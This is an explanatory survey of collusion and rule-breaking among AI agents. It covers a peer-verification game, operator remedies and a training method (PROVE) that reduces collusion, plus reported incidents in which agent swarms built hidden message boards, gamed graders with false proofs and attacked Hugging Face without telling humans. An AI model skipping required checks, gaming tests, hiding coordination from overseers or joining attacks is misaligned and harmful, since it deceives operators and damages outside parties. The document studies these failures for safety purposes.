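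The feedback also encourages agents to accept without the log. An agent that follows the rule is told its verdict was wrong whenever its partner was right, which happens in 87% of episodes when p = 0.87. Among the Qwen agents, the chance of accepting without the log for the first time rose from 30% after one such correction to 83% after three.

But the instructions ask agents for the highest total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Two agents that strictly complied would reject ten times and average about 26 points each, while two that always accepted would average about 174. The game therefore tests whether an agent keeps to a stated constraint when the reward and the feedback both favour breaking it.

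### Agreement, yielding and private relaxation

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways that pairs of agents came to both accept, each most common in a different model. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents negotiated openly in 90% of their runs, reasoning that since the full log would not fit, both should vote to accept. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually (62.5%) accepted first and earned the reward, and then the other lowered its standards too. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly (68%) each reached the same conclusion without discussing it.

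Luo and colleagues report that all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. When an agent that was still rejecting such work wrote a note relaxing the rule, its next verdict was an acceptance 97.2% of the time. After any other note, it was never an acceptance. For Qwen3.6 the figures were 63.8% and 11.4%. These are correlations, so a note might record a change that had already happened in the model instead of causing it.

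Two of the original experiments, as Rzeczpospolita reports them, help separate the possible causes. Erasing the agents' memory eliminated the joint acceptances, so these depend on the agents remembering their shared past. In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded acceptance itself, whether or not the work was right, and joint acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero. This is harder to reconcile with the arithmetic above, because an agent that cared only about points would have accepted even more readily. According to the newspaper, these agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so by the higher aim of judging the work correctly. If that is right, the feedback that their rejections were mistaken may have influenced them more than the points did.

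### Resuming a colluding pair with one thing changed

Once a pair has started to collude, its operator can remove the reward, punish the agents, replace one of them or erase their memories. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion*, whose failed market pilots were covered in the discussion of pricing, compared these remedies. This game avoids the problem with those markets because new agents have a clear default, which is to reject.

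Cahyono used only the code-checking tasks and cut the conversation to two rounds of 200-character messages. Each pair played for reward until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted. Cahyono then saved the pair's entire history and resumed it several times with a different change each time, so every remedy was tried on pairs with the same past. The resumed runs usually lasted five more episodes. The experiment used 15 histories from each of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 45 in all, and included 1,325 resumed or comparison runs.

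The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
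| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that never received a reward never jointly accepted. The reward was therefore needed to start the behaviour, but the second and third rows show that it wasn't needed to continue it. In the third row, every episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended and that the verification rule had not changed. One Gemini agent responded that "strict adherence led to failure, while a pragmatic approach was rewarded", described itself as torn, and then accepted. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement were as persistent as those that had drifted into accepting.

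### Why a 10-point penalty failed

The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the full log, while the ordinary reward still applied. Accepting then earned 10p − 10 on average and rejecting still earned 10(1 − p), so accepting was worse by 20(1 − p) for every p below 1. At p = 0.87, accepting earned −1.3 points and rejecting earned 1.3. Yet DeepSeek and Gemini pairs carried on almost exactly as before. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell from 83% to 66%, but not consistently, since only 6 of its 15 histories showed less collusion. An agent's current incentive for its own verdict can't explain why collusion persisted.

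The pair's incentive is less clear. Each agent expects 8.7 + 8.7 − 10 = 7.4 points if both accept, because each also benefits from the other's acceptance, but only 2.6 if both reject. An agent that rejects while its partner accepts expects 10 points, and its partner expects 0. The penalty turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma much like the one between the two shops, so a pair that expected to keep playing could have had a strategic reason to keep accepting. A penalty above 14.8 points would have removed that reason too, by making joint acceptance worth less than joint rejection.

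Agents that learn from past scores could also have misread the unexplained penalty. When both agents had done their tasks correctly, joint acceptance now earned 10 points instead of 20, but the joint rejections in their memory had earned 0. The results after the reward stopped are better evidence that incentives no longer influenced the agents, because accepting could no longer earn them points.

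When agents received an audit message explaining that they were penalized because accepting without receiving the log had broken the rule, joint acceptance by GPT-6-Luna fell to 19%, with a drop in all 15 histories. The penalty was the same number of points as before. The message had much less effect on DeepSeek and Gemini, which still accepted jointly in more than four-fifths of episodes.

### Replacing an agent and erasing its memory

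Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair by wiping its memory but keeping its name. With the reward stopped, the new agents never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. The remaining agents still accepted unverified work in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. GPT-6-Luna's rate was also 73% when a notice told the remaining agent that its partner was new and remembered nothing.

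The Q-learning sellers' high prices depended on a familiar rival, but the language-model agents had learned, roughly, that a summary is good enough, and they could carry that lesson to new partners. Cahyono draws the same contrast. If an operator separates a colluding pair without also dealing with what is stored in their memory, each agent may go on to approve unverified work elsewhere.

If the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept as well. Within five episodes, collusion formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs formed it in all 15 runs either way. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model, though the pace depended a good deal on how readily that model accepted by default.

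Wiping both agents' memories after the reward had stopped ended collusion in every history. If the reward was still in place, collusion developed again after the wipe, and DeepSeek pairs were soon accepting jointly in 79% of episodes.

The effect of deleting part of the agents' memory varied by model. Without their earlier chat, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding and joint acceptance fell to 45% for Gemini pairs, but it stayed at 100% for DeepSeek pairs. Deleting the private notes had less effect than their role in the early episodes would suggest, leaving joint acceptance at 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 90% for Gemini. Perhaps the notes help an agent to change its mind, after which its record of accepting is enough to keep it accepting.

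In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let agents remember only their five most recent episodes after the reward stopped. Joint acceptance fell to 24% over the first five episodes and to zero over the next five, when the agents no longer remembered any rewarded episode. Pairs with full memory stayed at 72% throughout. For this model, then, collusion did not sustain itself without a reward, and the agents needed to remember having been rewarded.

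Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so persistence might be just repetition. To test this, Cahyono took histories from before the first joint acceptance, which consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Agents accepted in 88 of 90 first verdicts. This is only weak evidence against repetition, because the new rule allowed what the feedback had encouraged all along.

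The repaired channel is a better test. Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made Bob's work faulty. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. An agent that was just repeating its earlier behavior would have accepted all of it. Of the remedies that left the agents' memories alone, only repairing the channel worked reliably in all three models, and it did not require catching an offender first. The cause was easy to find in this experiment because the experimenters had built it in.

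These results all come from one game and from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start colluding might stop more easily. The type of task also matters. When Cahyono repeated most of the tests on database questions with five GPT-6-Luna histories, the agents again kept colluding after the reward ended unannounced, but when they were told it had ended, they jointly accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

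### Is this collusion or common sense?

An employee required to obtain a document that cannot be sent will eventually stop asking for it, and few people would call that a conspiracy. The agents' partner was usually right, and the agents were told that each rejection of good work was a mistake. Cahyono accepts much of this, calling the initial shift "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed", but sees a problem when agents continue to skip checks afterwards, with no reward and a new partner.

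Some exploratory tests on GPT-6-Luna support the charitable reading, that colluding agents had relaxed their standard of evidence but still relied on evidence and didn't cover for each other. An auditor asked colluding agents whether the full log had arrived, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no". None of the 60 answers was a lie, although the agents had just accepted 50 of the 60 pieces of work concerned. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for acceptance as a favour, colluding agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. With no messages at all, they accepted work in 4 of 60 cases.

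Still, the agents could always follow the rule by rejecting. Doing so meant forgoing the reward, but their instructions specified whether the rule or the reward took priority.

Experiments with impossible coding tasks show that models can respond to such a conflict differently. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger ones generally did so more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used problems with one faulty test and let agents report the fault. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 agents shown such a record reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so an impossible requirement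 doesn't force an agent to break the rule. These results aren't good evidence that Anthropic's models in general are less likely to copy cheats, because Vaid tested only one of them and cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found that a peer's example had a smaller effect. The experiment gave 1,260 agents from seven models coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, with a scripted teammate in the group chat. When the teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. This rose to 66.2% when the teammate said that it had cheated and that everyone did, and fell to 55.7% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. Most of the cheating thus came from the models and the situation they were in, which supports the objection.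 But the teammate's excuse did spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those who had read the excuse claimed that cheating was normal, against 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. The effect may have been larger in Vaid's experiment because the agents there saw working code with an official mark of approval, which the reward supplies in the peer-verification game.

The word "collusion" fits some of the pairs better than others. Agents that agree in the chat to accept each other's work are colluding in the ordinary sense. When agents separately decide to relax the rule, each does what benefits it most regardless of the other, and continues when the partner is gone, so their behavior is closer to two individual violations that happen to coincide. Both cases count as unwanted cooperation under the broad definition of Hammond and colleagues, but they call for different remedies. For instance,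 a monitor that reads the chat could catch an open agreement but not separate decisions, which don't appear there.

The harm to the operator is the same in both. In the untrained Qwen model's runs, 13% of the work was wrong, and the agents accepted about four-fifths of it. Repeated rejections would at least have alerted the operator that the channel was too narrow, but repeated acceptances look like successful checking. Human organisations have a similar problem called the normalization of deviance, a concept from a study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how a practice that violates safety norms gradually comes to seem normal because it repeatedly doesn't lead to disaster, without anyone meaning harm. Each time agents accept unverified work that turns out to be right, it has the same effect on them.

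The impossible rule appears to be only part of the cause. Luo and colleagues also ran the untrained Qwen agents in a version of the game where the complete log could be sent. The agents still accepted work without it in 47.5% of all verdicts, or 35% under a looser check that compared only letters and digits. By either check, when the full log had not arrived, the agents accepted the work about 95% of the time, although they could have rejected it or asked for the missing log.

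## Harmful coordination in large groups of agents

When two agents stop checking each other's work, the damage is limited to what those two produce. In a group of hundreds, one agent's shortcut can spread to the others within minutes, and the agents can divide up a project that none of them could finish alone. Large groups are also often made up of copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes even when they never communicate.

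A rare behaviour is more likely to appear in a larger group of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to cheat, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents discovers it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten agents and 70% for 1,200. If the agents can communicate, all of them may learn the method from a single discovery.

### Copies of one model make the same choices

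In the same series of experiments as its pricing game, Anthropic found that copies can behave very much alike. When 30 agents began building a computer game at the same time, 18 created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

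These coincidences are harmless, but the same tendency can bring down a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents were not colluding. They faced a social dilemma, in which asking more often helps an agent if the others ask less often, and every copy settled on the same selfish strategy.

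Similarity also weakens the common safeguard of asking several agents and going with the majority. If five reviewers each miss an error 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will miss it only 0.9% of the time. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, the majority will miss an error 10% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and often different models. Its examples therefore most closely resemble one company starting many copies of an agent on similar tasks at the same time, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

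### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, intending each to work alone. Two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board inside a software store that they all used. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

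ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. The board began when an agent assigned one of these targets decided that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out answers that would have earned them full marks. They didn't submit them and stop, because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a scorer. The agents spent the following days trying to defeat the scorer they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked. Hundreds of copies acted on the same false belief, which they may have picked up from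 the paper or from each other, and adding more agents did not correct it.

The group was fairly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it. The agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing it, and some began signing their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These conventions sometimes failed, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead.

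Some agents also ran experiments that risked ending their own runs and could help only the other agents. When one of these experiments shut an agent down for good, the rest noticed its silence and warned each other not to repeat the test. A lone agent could not have learned from that experiment. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even in a very long run. It adds that some of the coordination may have been a distraction, and the group had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

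This cooperation did not depend on the rewards and punishments that sustain a cartel. No one can later repay an agent whose run is about to end. METR found only a few explicit trades and did not notice agents free-riding on the others' work. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work as subagents, which take their tasks from another agent, made them too ready to defer to their peers.

### What the agents gave as reasons

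METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

Some agents treated the others' participation as a reason to carry on. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

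Very few agents resisted. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did. Some said that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. Ethical objections occasionally changed what the group did. One agent asked the other agents on the board, rather than the people running the test, whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

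### How far the incident generalises

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had turned off for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

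According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so both claims are the company's own assessments. If the reported drop is accurate, the incident is weak evidence of how often released products would do the same.

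The missing filters explain why nothing blocked the attack, but not why so many agents joined it. Reduced refusals may be part of the reason. OpenAI also had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

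METR's evidence is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, read most of the transcripts. METR used the model because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but could not rule this out.

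Agents have also opened unsanctioned channels in other cases. Clark (2026), writing in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, describes about 18,000 posts on a German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look things up on the web without posting anything, but in mid-June they used the wiki to ask for answers and pool results. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. All of these cases come from tests or training, so they don't show how common such channels are in ordinary use.

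### Cheating and protest in a group with open channels

Google DeepMind studied a swarm, a large group of agents that work in parallel, in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents were allowed to communicate through a public message board and direct messages, and they had a library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the grader.

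In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one stuck agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off a trivial statement as a proof of the conjecture. The false proofs appeared in the library beside the real ones, and other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had passed off false proofs for the other 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine cheated without hesitation, five refused at first and then cheated, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed the flaw. The headline cheating rate of 14% understates the temptation because it includes the agents that didn't notice. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated.

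The five agents that switched to cheating had seen cheats go unpunished, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing to the cheats. Each problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem only for a cheat to submit first. Clark reports that some agents switched after this happened to them repeatedly.

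Agents that refused to cheat often policed the others without being asked. One audited the library, worked out what had happened and told three others that the proofs contained no mathematics. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to exploit it, posted a warning on the public board and filed a bug report. Others stopped work in protest, proposed repairs to the grader, or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

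None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. Clark explains that the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

### Why one group protested and the other did not

About a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected openly, while none of the agents in METR's transcripts reported the attack to a human. The two cases involved different models and different victims. DeepMind's cheating agents took problems from other members of their group, so honest agents had their own reasons to complain. On OpenAI's board, cheating helped the other members and harmed an outside company. Agents may be better at policing harm to their own group than harm their group does to outsiders, and collusion usually involves harm to outsiders. The two cases differ in many ways, so this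 is only one possible explanation.

Anderson suggests another explanation. DeepMind gave every agent access to its board, but agents were unlikely to find OpenAI's hidden board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it.

The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents channels that are attractive to use and that people can monitor and audit. In passages quoted by The Indian Express, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will build hidden ones. Borrowing from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, they also want rules that the agents help to make, and penalties that start small and increase for repeated offences. They don't think the problem was simply a faulty grader, because cheats can look for new flaws faster than people can repair old ones.

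The run supports one part of this argument, since the whistleblowers could audit the false proofs only because the library was open. There is less evidence that agents deprived of channels will create hidden ones, because the experiment as reported had no comparison group without channels. The wiki and OpenAI's message board show that some agents will build a channel when they have none, but they don't show that providing an approved channel would have prevented this. A useful test would run the same tasks with and without an open board and count the hidden channels in each case.

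An open channel also does little good unless someone checks it and can act on what they find. In DeepMind's experiment, 62 agents overlooked fraud that was visible in their library, and the organisers saw the complaints too late. The library made things worse in one respect, because it distributed each false proof as soon as the grader accepted it. Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices even though they were using a public listings board.

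### Whether groups behave worse than their members

The first of Anderson's four lessons from the incidents is that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups. According to Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of one incident, a hacking group spread an espionage campaign across many Claude agents, and the separate parts looked harmless enough to get past the company's safeguards. This is good evidence that monitoring agents one at a time can miss harm they cause together. It doesn't show that agents corrupt each other, because people planned the campaign and divided the work.

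Anderson supports that stronger claim by citing Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the underlying model did as a single agent. This is the right kind of comparison because only the group changes, not the model. Anderson's summary doesn't give the size of the effect or its cause. Peers might make an agent less scrupulous, or each member might see too little of the task to recognise the harm.

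Neither large incident can settle whether the example of their peers leads agents to cheat. Most agents that used OpenAI's board joined the attack, but they were probably inclined to cheat before they found the board. The five DeepMind agents that refused at first and later joined in are better evidence, though they may have been responding more to the race than to the others' example. Vaid's experiment, described earlier, in which agents copied cheats from a shared record, isolates the influence of peers better, but it used small teams.

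Groups may also have abilities that their members lack. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Its Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents assigned to sections of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside those sections, and within them the two methods found similar numbers per token. The forum therefore didn't clearly make the agents better at examining a given piece of code. They gained by choosing where to look, building tools and specialising. The sacrificial experiments on OpenAI's board are a clearer example of agents doing together what none could have done alone.

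### Whether copies go wrong together

Anderson also argues that failures which depend on the situation are more dangerous than they look, because many copies of an agent may meet the same situation at once. Even an agent with no lasting hidden goal might behave well almost everywhere but badly when it faces an impossible task, and thousands of copies facing impossible tasks could then misbehave together.

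The Hugging Face incident supports a limited version of this argument. Once agents were on the board, they behaved very similarly. But even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, the 1,200 agents on the board were just 6% of those launched. METR examined only agents that had used the board, so it can't say whether the others behaved well, cheated alone or never found the board. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a whole population started misbehaving at once.

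Anderson distinguishes two ways such failures could spread. Agents could pass harmful ideas to each other, or many agents could read the same harmful text in a shared environment such as a company's code. Research on the first has had mixed results. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the risk easy to mitigate for now, though their simulations may not have reproduced the ideas that would spread in a real swarm. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied spread through hidden associations in text, which would be much harder to filter. Anderson offers an argument for the second but no incident, so the idea that all the agents inside an AI company could suddenly turn harmful is still conjecture.

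Anderson's advice doesn't depend on that scenario. He recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example of why, because GPT-5.6 Sol was reading transcripts from copies of itself and a related model.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

The most speculative of the four lessons is that rogue groups will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Anderson gives three reasons. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they recruit more. Ambitious goals also spread more easily inside a group, because the agents that hold them seek more influence. And when people or accidents shut groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive.

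The agents on OpenAI's board looked for help when they were stuck, which fits the idea about recruitment. Their methods also escalated within three days, from asking for ideas to attacking a company. But their goal did not grow beyond passing their tests, as Anderson acknowledges.

Anderson cites, as evidence of survival, that agents set up a message board again after OpenAI had cleared an earlier one. But according to METR, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and the agent that started the main board two days later worked out for itself that it could communicate there. Copies facing the same obstacle therefore seem to have reinvented the same solution, which supports the argument about similarity better than the one about survival. Training could still carry the habit from one group to the next, since OpenAI's agents had used such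 boards in training since May.

### Whether fixing one failure makes another worse

Anderson also concludes that developers will have trouble avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion all at once. Agents that defer to their peers may join a harmful group, while agents that stick stubbornly to their own task may fight anyone who gets in the way. The first failure has occurred at OpenAI, and the second in an Anthropic experiment where agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work on one codebase. These cases don't yet prove that reducing one failure makes the other worse.

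Two other experiments by Anthropic come closer to testing such a trade-off, in this case between trusting other agents too much and too little. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Agents that trusted too readily did badly. In the other, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. To choose correctly, they had to share what each knew privately and believe a member that contradicted the consensus. Anthropic argues that simply making agents more sceptical would help against the liar but make the group decision worse.

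Yet Mythos 5 did best on both problems. Its accuracy stayed near 85% as the liar lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a smaller line from Anthropic, fell to 62%. Its groups also made the right decision in about 85% of cases, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. A more capable model can evidently improve on both problems at once, so the trade-off isn't fixed. But the Mythos 5 groups still made the wrong decision about 15% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

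## Training agents not to collude

Agents that stop checking each other's work know the rule they are breaking. Their operator can shorten their memory, change their rewards or watch them more closely, but none of these measures changes the model itself. Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, instead uses reinforcement learning to train agents to follow the rule in the peer-verification game. The agents keep their full memory and are still told after most rejections that they were wrong. This is the clearest test so far of whether training can remove a tendency to collude.

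### Why a penalty for harm is not enough

In that game, agents earn points for correct verdicts. A partner's work is usually correct, so accepting it unread earns more than rejecting it. Training a model with those points as the reward would reinforce the behaviour the developer wants to remove.

An obvious fix is to penalize an agent more for accepting faulty work. Suppose an agent's reward is +1 for accepting correct work or rejecting faulty work, −1 for rejecting correct work, and −(1 + λ) for accepting faulty work, where λ is the extra penalty for harm. If no log has arrived and the partner's work is correct with probability p, the expected reward is p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) for accepting and (1 − p) − p for rejecting. Rejecting is better only if λ is greater than (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

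At p = 0.87, roughly the untrained model's success rate, that threshold is about 11.4. With λ = 11, accepting earns −0.69 and rejecting earns −0.74, so the agent should still accept. With λ = 12, accepting earns −0.82, so the agent should reject. But if the model improves until p is 0.90, the threshold rises to 16, and accepting again earns more than rejecting. The threshold is 196 at p = 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The penalty has to grow because faulty work becomes rarer, so each faulty piece must count for more. Luo and colleagues add that a very large λ makes training erratic because a few rare events then dominate the rewards.

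### A reward for evidence

PROVE avoids the problem by rewarding evidence. A simple program cuts the partner's log into pieces of 50 characters and counts the log as delivered if at least 99% of the pieces appear word for word in the partner's messages. Each verdict then earns the following reward.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
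| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by one point whatever p is, so no penalty needs tuning and a more capable partner doesn't change the incentive. An agent that gets the log and judges the work correctly more than half the time averages more than 0, so it has a reason to ask for the log instead of rejecting everything.

This reward penalizes the same act as Cahyono's 10-point penalty, which barely changed how DeepSeek and Gemini pairs behaved. But Cahyono's agents had to learn from the penalty themselves, and their memory was full of acceptances that had been rewarded. In PROVE, the agents play for the original points and never see the new reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights.

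A ten-episode game involves hundreds of calls to the model but only twenty verdicts, so PROVE gives each call a reward for the outcome it controls. Suppose both agents solve their tasks in the third episode but neither log gets through. Alice accepts Bob's work anyway, and Bob rejects hers. Alice gets feedback that her verdict was right, and Bob gets feedback that his was wrong, but the training rewards favour Bob.

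| Call | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | +1 | +1 |
| Sending messages | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Giving the verdict | −1 | 0 |
| Private note written after the second episode | −1 | 0 |

Each call an agent makes for its own task gets a reward of +1 if the agent's answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each message gets the average of the two verdict rewards, because messages affect what both agents can check. A private note gets the same reward as the agent's next verdict, so Alice's earlier note gets the same −1 as the acceptance that followed it.

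PROVE plays each sequence of tasks four times and compares each call with the same call in the other runs. If Alice accepts in one run and rejects at the same point in the other three, the average reward for the verdict is −0.25. Her acceptance earns less than that average, so training makes it less likely and the rejections more likely. If the algorithm gave each run a single score, a run with one unsupported acceptance would score higher than runs with two, and training would reinforce every call in it, including the acceptance.

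The comparison has no effect when all four runs agree. Untrained agents never accept without the log in the first episode, so a one-episode game would leave training nothing to correct. Luo and colleagues therefore used six-episode games, which are long enough for joint acceptance to appear. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 of these games, some with a channel wide enough for the log and some with one too narrow. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

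### What changed after training

Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten task sequences that they had kept out of training, over the original ten episodes.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents accept, narrow channel (share of episodes) | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent accepts without the log, narrow channel (share of verdicts) | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agent accepts without the log, wide channel (share of verdicts) | 47.5% | 33.0% |
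| Agent solves its own task, both channels | 87.0% | 86.5% |

With the narrow channel, nine of the ten trained pairs never jointly accepted. In the tenth, an agent that had rejected for seven episodes wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". It accepted in the eighth episode, and both agents rejected again in the ninth. The effect also lasted beyond the length of the training games. In the last four episodes, untrained pairs jointly accepted 97.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for trained pairs.

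Training had little or no effect on the agents' own work. They solved 346 of 400 tasks after training, compared with 348 before. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest decline remains possible.

The rewards for task-solving seem to have preserved the agents' ability to solve tasks. Luo and colleagues trained a second version without these rewards and compared the two on six-episode games after four of the twelve training rounds. The full version jointly accepted in 8.3% of episodes and solved 86.7% of its tasks, while the version without task rewards jointly accepted in 25.0% and solved 80.8%. The worker and reviewer share the same weights, so training aimed only at the reviewer also changes the worker. Luo and colleagues did not test any other part of the method by removing it, so their case against a harm penalty rests on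 algebra rather than on a failed training run.

The effect of training persisted when the game changed slightly. When the researchers reworded the rule, trained pairs never jointly accepted, while untrained pairs did so in 51.7% of episodes. With half the message limit, the rates were 0% for trained pairs and 40.0% for untrained pairs, and with double the limit they were 1.7% and 51.7%.

When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted the partner's work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. But the partner accepted the trained agent's work without the log in 69.0% of verdicts, hardly less than before. Joint acceptance fell to 8.5% of episodes because it requires both agents to accept. An operator who counts only joint acceptances would miss that most of the trained agent's work still goes unchecked.

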